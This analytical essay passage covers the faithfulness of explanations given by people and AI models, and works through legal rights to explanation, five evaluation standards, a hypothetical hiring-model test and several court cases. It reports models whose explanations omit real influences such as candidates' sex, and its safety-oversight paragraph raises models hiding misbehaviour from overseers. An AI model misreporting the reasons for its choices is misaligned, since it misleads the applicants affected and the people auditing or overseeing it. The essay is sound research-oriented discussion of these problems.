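In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) report three experiments in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers suspected that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions.

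To test this, Bonezzi and colleagues asked about 400 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Half gave their rating straight away. The others first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know. The researchers ran the experiment again with two other tasks, recruiters assessing video interviews and radiologists reading scans, using about 400 people for each.

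| Decision-maker | Rating given straight away | Rating after trying to explain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

People claimed to understand how the human decided much better than how the algorithm did, but most of that difference disappeared when they had to explain the process. Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this illusion of understanding partly to projection, in which people imagine how they would decide and assume that another person does the same.

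They tested this explanation by changing how well people thought they understood their own judgment. Some participants read that ordinary people find it easy to assess a prisoner's risk, and others read that ordinary people find it very difficult. Participants then rated how well they understood the judge's or the algorithm's process, before and after trying to explain it. Ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points among people who had read that the task was easy, but by only 0.48 among those who had read that it was difficult. Ratings for the algorithm fell by amounts that did not differ reliably between the two groups. In another experiment, people who first described how they differed from a radiologist had a weaker illusion of understanding radiologists.

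These ratings measure how well people think they understand a decision, not how well they actually understand it. Projection may sometimes give the right answer, since people resemble one another in the ways Hill describes. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, outsiders who hadn't seen the applicant's file correctly guessed what had influenced readers' judgments of her intelligence. The experiments therefore undermine our confidence that we understand recruiters, but they don't show that we understand recruiters no better than we understand machines.

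They also don't show which standard should change. Someone who realises she never understood how recruiters choose could demand less of algorithms or more of recruiters.

### What the explanation is for

How much explanation an applicant should get depends partly on why she is owed one. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people need to know the basis of a decision to appeal it, and that knowing the reasons can give them confidence that the process was fair. Some philosophers have recently argued that people who make high-stakes decisions about others owe them due consideration as well as disclosure. If so, a company that can't tell what its model responds to has a problem even if no applicant asks for an explanation, because it can't know whether it has given each application due consideration.

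European law gives people some rights to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Where the law allows such decisions, a non-binding recital mentions a right to have them explained. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company thought an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it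 had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

The court partly agrees with Zerilli and colleagues, since it prefers an explanation that people can use to a technical description. But the words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must also be true of the procedure. If the hiring model decides alone, its statement that the other applicant had "more relevant experience" would be poor evidence that the company had met this requirement. The company would need to know what the model would have decided if the files had been different.

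Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them and are made using the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right could apply even if a recruiter has the final say. It was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Because Article 86 depends on a system counting as high-risk, rejected applicants may be unable to rely on it before then.

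## Five standards applied to one decision

European law entitles people to an explanation of the procedure a company "actually applied" to their data, but an explanation can be true of a decision in more than one way. A rejected applicant might want to hear a good reason, a reason that made a difference, or every reason that made a difference. Here are five standards, starting with the easiest to meet:

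- The *justification standard*: the stated reason supports the choice.
- The *difference standard*: at least one factor that the explanation cites made a difference to the choice.
- The *omission standard*: the explanation leaves out no factor whose effect is above a set size.
- The *observer standard*: the explanation is more accurate than an informed observer's.
- The *process standard*: the explanation describes the internal steps that led to the choice.

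Meeting a harder standard doesn't guarantee meeting an easier one. A recruiter who says she picked an applicant because he went to her old school may be right about what made the difference, but her reason is a poor justification for the choice.

### Testing the hiring model

One choice between two equally qualified applicants can't show what a model usually responds to. So suppose the company runs its model on 1,000 pairs of files in which one applicant clearly has more experience. The model picks one applicant from each pair and explains why. The company then changes one thing in each pair and runs the model again.

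| What the company changes | Pairs in which the choice changes | Original explanations that cite this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the experience gap | 55% | 95% |
| Swaps the order of the files | 30% | 0% |
| Swaps the applicants' names | 2% | 0% |

The company also needs to know how often the choice changes for no good reason. The model picks its words partly at random, and Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that removing a comma can change a model's answer. If adding a blank line to the files also changes the choice in 2% of pairs, the names may have no effect. Such variation is unlikely to explain the 30%.

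### Is the reason any good?

To apply the justification standard, the company can show the files and the stated reason to someone who knows the job, because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, technical terms may convince a layperson when a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. "More relevant experience" is a good reason in the test pairs whenever the model picks the more experienced applicant, but it was a weak one in the original case, where the two applicants were equally qualified on balance.

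The choice blindness experiments showed that people easily find such reasons, even for choices they never made. Models also find them easily. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong, so a reason can satisfy a reader without being good.

### Did anything it cites matter?

The difference standard requires the company to change a factor that the explanations cite and check whether the choice changes. Nearly all the explanations cite experience, and reversing the experience gap changes the choice in 55% of pairs, more than any other change the company tried, so the explanations pass as a group.

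The explanations may not pass when judged individually. Experience is cited in 95% of them, but reversing the experience gap changes only 55% of the choices. So in at least 40% of the pairs, the explanation cites experience even though reversing the gap doesn't change the choice. A company that promises each applicant a reason that made a difference can't rely on the average.

People do fairly well on this standard when the factors are in front of them, as in the study by Morris and colleagues. They did worse in Nisbett and Bellows's job-application study.

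Models' explanations help other models predict their answers, so they must often cite something that matters to those answers. But Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations supplied 42.8% of the possible improvement in predictive accuracy on questions about diabetes and only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, so a good result in one field is weak evidence about hiring.

Randomness explains some of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues calculated that for one model, Qwen3-32B, even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%. The model's explanations scored 35.6%, so most of the shortfall must have another cause.

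### Does it leave out anything important?

Suppose the company decides that an explanation must mention any factor that changes the choice in more than 10% of pairs. Experience is above that threshold, and the explanations nearly always mention it. The names are below it, so the explanations don't have to mention them. But the order of the files changes the choice in 30% of pairs and no explanation mentions it, so the explanations fail the omission standard. They would pass only if the company raised the threshold to at least 30%.

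*Walk the Talk?* describes a real case of this kind. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, now long out of date, whether a 54-year-old man (candidate A) or a 26-year-old woman (candidate B) was more qualified to be a nurse. The model preferred B in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it preferred B in 30%. Its explanations often cited age, skills and personality, but none mentioned sex.

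*Walk the Talk?* scores a model's explanations by how closely the factors' effects on its answers correlate with how often the explanations cite them, rather than by setting a threshold. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with wide margins of error.

A high correlation can hide a large omission. The two columns of the hiring table correlate at 0.85, although the explanations never mention the second-largest influence. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, which asked who was "generally incompetent". Its explanations always cited what the men were doing and almost never cited their wealth. A threshold would have caught this omission, because wealth had about three-quarters as much effect as what the men were doing.

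But one threshold won't suit every factor. If the company compares 50,000 pairs a year and the 2% effect of names is real, names change 1,000 choices. Names often indicate sex or ethnicity, so the company has good reason to set a much lower threshold for them than for the layout of a file.

Some omissions have a more benign cause. All three models usually answered the bake-sale question with "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, these two models often picked the man asking for help. *Walk the Talk?* suggests that safety training had made the models cautious about social groups, and that their explanations did not reveal this.

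People would probably fail the omission standard too, at least for influences they don't think of as reasons, such as an item's position in the stocking study.

### Is it better than an observer's account?

To apply the observer standard, the company needs someone else's account to compare with the model's. Suppose a colleague watches the model make 100 choices and guesses that experience would change 45% of them, order 20% and names 5%. He is off by 10, 10 and 3 percentage points, or 23 in total. Asked the same question, the model answers 80%, 0% and 0%, so it is off by 25, 30 and 2 points, or 57 in total. The model therefore fails this standard on these numbers, which are also imaginary.

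The result of any observer test depends on the observer. No explanation could do better than an auditor who has run all the swaps, and even a bad explanation might do better than a colleague who guesses wildly. The observer standard is therefore a good test of privileged access, but it would be strange to require every explanation to meet it.

In the study by Morris and colleagues, people described how they had made their choices more accurately than observers did. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, readers were no better than outsiders at identifying what had influenced their judgments. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, a model's own explanations helped predict its behavior slightly better than explanations from other models, but those other models had not been shown a hundred of its choices.

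Some of that small advantage may also have come from written reasoning that the rivals couldn't see. The Gemma 3 models, the only ones tested that don't write such reasoning, had the smallest advantage. But they still had one, which is some evidence that the rest came from elsewhere.

### Does it describe the steps?

Swapping the files, however many times, cannot show whether an explanation meets the process standard because, as with the recruiter, the order could either distort the comparison of experience or favour the first name directly.

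Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that comparing a model's outputs measures only their *self-consistency*. A model's answers and explanations could agree even if it produced them in different ways. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests often gave different results, which is hard to explain if they all measure faithfulness.

This objection is strong against anyone who claims that such tests meet the process standard, but weaker against the hiring company's use of swaps. By swapping the files, the company learns that their order affects the model's choice, which is a fact about what the model does and not only about whether its sentences agree. The company can then check whether the model's explanations mention this effect. It can't learn from swaps how the order affects the choice or where the explanations come from.

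Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that gets a little closer to the model's workings, though they still call it a measure of self-consistency. They estimate how much each fragment of the prompt contributed to the answer and how much to the explanation, then compare the two patterns. If the word "first" contributed heavily to the choice and hardly at all to the explanation, the patterns would differ.

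They also require similar patterns for an explanation to be faithful, which seems too strict. If the company trained its model to state "I tend to favour the first file", the sentence could accurately describe many of the model's choices, even if the model produced it in response to quite different parts of the prompt.

Both people and models have failed the process standard. Many choosers in Morris and colleagues' study misreported their shortcuts, and Anthropic's model incorrectly described how it added 36 and 59. Neither result shows how often a person or a model describes every step correctly.

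### What courts ask of officials

Courts have long had to decide how closely to examine an official's reasons. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), livestock agencies in Kansas City challenged the rates that the Secretary of Agriculture allowed them to charge. A lower court let them question him about how he had studied the evidence and whom he had consulted. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he should never have had to answer, because examining a judge in this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility" and officials deserve the same respect. A court that follows this rule reviews an official's findings and the evidence for them, which is close to applying the justification standard.

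There is an exception for strong signs of bad faith. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce decided to add a citizenship question to the census, explaining that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The U.S. Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) called the decision "reasonable and reasonably explained" on the evidence before the Secretary.

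But internal records showed that he had started working towards adding the question about a week after taking office, with no hint that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director, who didn't know why he wanted the question, saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". Staff approached two other offices before the Secretary contacted the Attorney General. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the only reason he had given "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to his department.

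So a reason can meet the justification standard and still fail in court because it had almost nothing to do with the decision. But the court did not go as far as the omission standard. It held that judges may not reject an official's stated reasons simply because he may have had others, and it accepted that unstated political considerations routinely influence policy. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the court still went too far, objecting that it had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

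The census case is an imperfect guide to confabulation, because "contrived" suggests that someone made the reason up on purpose. A court might be more lenient with an official who sincerely gave a reason that had not affected the decision. It might also never find out that the reason had no effect, since the judges in this case relied on thousands of pages of internal documents.

Courts have tested decisions with mixed motives in a way that resembles the company's swaps. *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle*, a case summary from the free-speech organisation FIRE, describes a teacher who told a radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. He had previously sworn at students and made obscene gestures at girls. The school board didn't renew his contract, and he sued.

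Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous court in 1977, set out a two-step test. Doyle had to show that his constitutionally protected call had been a motivating factor in the board's decision. The board could then defend itself by showing that it would probably have made the same decision without the call. Without this second step, making the call could have left Doyle better off than doing nothing.

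The board could only argue about what it would have done. The hiring company can swap the order of the files in a rejected applicant's own pair and rerun the model several times to allow for chance. If she still loses, the order probably wasn't why she was rejected. The company would not have this defence in 30% of pairs.

### When more than one cause is enough

A board with two sufficient motives could pass this test for each of them. If Doyle's call and his gestures were each enough for the board to end his career at the school, removing only one would not have changed the decision.

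The company has the same problem. In 15% to 45% of the pairs, neither swap alone changes the choice; the exact share depends on how many pairs are sensitive to both experience and order. In some of these unchanged pairs, experience and order may both have favoured the same applicant, with either one enough to decide the choice. The company could look for such cases by reversing the experience gap and swapping the order of the files at the same time.

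The justification standard still applies unchanged, because whether a reason is good doesn't depend on how many causes a choice had. The difference standard should be amended to count a cited factor if removing it would change the choice once any other sufficient causes are also removed.

The omission standard needs a better way to measure the size of an effect, because removing two sufficient causes one at a time makes both look irrelevant. One option is *Shapley values*, which Parcalabescu and Frank use to divide credit among parts of a prompt. If experience and order are added to the files one at a time, whichever comes first settles the choice and gets all the credit, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two possible sequences, so its average credit is ½. Both are well above a threshold of 10%, so an explanation that cites only experience fails.

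The observer standard also remains valid, as long as the chooser and the observer are both trying to say which factors would have been enough to produce the choice. It helps if the test changes more than one detail at a time. Mayne and colleagues let their questions differ in up to two details, partly because changing only one misses how factors combine.

Only the process standard might require a single process. If it requires one sequence of steps from the files to the choice, no explanation can meet it when two processes run in parallel. An explanation can still meet it if the standard allows descriptions of several routes, which a correct account of adding 36 and 59 would have to include. The other standards concern which factors matter or how good the reason is, so they don't require the explanation to say how many processes were at work.

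### Which standard for which purpose?

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) suggests putting faithfulness first in health care, finance and law, and plausibility first in education and entertainment. A student who asks for the value of 5! learns more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than from a true report that the model had memorised the answer. But a doctor could harm a patient by trusting a model whose explanation cites blood tests when its epilepsy prediction actually relies on the number of days since the last appointment.

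Both examples are convincing, but fields are too broad a guide because people in the same field want explanations for different purposes. Hiring involves at least four such purposes.

If a manager only wants advice, and she checks the model's arguments about each applicant against the files and makes up her own mind, the justification standard is enough. It isn't enough if she can't check the arguments or doesn't have time to, because she is then trusting the model's judgment.

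An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs the difference and omission standards applied to her own case. If she hears only about experience, she may spend her appeal describing her years in payroll when her best argument is that she would have been chosen if her file had been on top.

Someone auditing the model for bias needs the omission standard, with a low threshold for names and anything else that indicates sex or ethnicity. He should get his evidence from swaps, not from the model's explanations, which in the nurse example would have led him to think there was no bias. Explanations can still suggest factors to test that he hasn't thought of, such as an applicant's hobbies.

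Safety oversight is harder, because overseers are looking for rare, serious misbehaviour, possibly by a model with an incentive to hide it. Mayne and colleagues warn that their score is an average and may not be enough to protect against the worst case. They also don't know whether models that explain themselves well in ordinary tasks would still do so when they had a reason not to. Overseers therefore have the strongest case for the process standard. They may not need all of it, though, because reasoning text that reliably revealed a harmful plan would be valuable even if it misdescribed how the model does arithmetic.

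### Judging explanations by their usefulness

In their 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models' explanations are highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. They want researchers to assess whether explanations are *actionable*, meaning they help people make better-informed decisions and act effectively.

One of their proposals is that models should supply arguments and leave decisions to people. A medical model would present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor would decide. Several models could also be used to present arguments for different views, so that a group doesn't settle on one too early. Researchers could test these uses by comparing people's decisions with and without the explanations, including their accuracy, their speed and how often people overrule good advice.

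This makes sense when the explanation is an argument about the world. "She has six years in payroll" is useful to the manager if it is true and relevant, whatever role it played inside the model. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also want people to use explanations to audit and contest automated decisions, which requires explanations that accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

They recognise this, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and that actionability complements faithfulness without replacing it. This leaves their position in some tension, because if explanations are questionably faithful and it is unsafe to act on unfaithful ones, the usefulness of explanations is also questionable, except where people can check the argument for themselves.

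Their case for doubting faithfulness rests partly on the claim that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, which is also open to dispute. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations is slight evidence against it, as is the work by Atkinson and colleagues on shared internal parts.

The position paper itself contains evidence for the most serious objection to relying on usefulness. Persuasive explanations can make people worse at noticing a model's mistakes, and people already tend to rely too much on automated advice. So an explanation might save time and increase confidence while leading to worse decisions. Measuring the quality of decisions, as Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend, would reveal this where researchers know the right answer.

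For a rejected applicant, the right answer is the actual reason she lost. Researchers could give applicants the model's reasons and test whether they help applicants decide when to appeal. But to score the results, the researchers would first have to swap the order of the files to find out which applicants had lost because of it.
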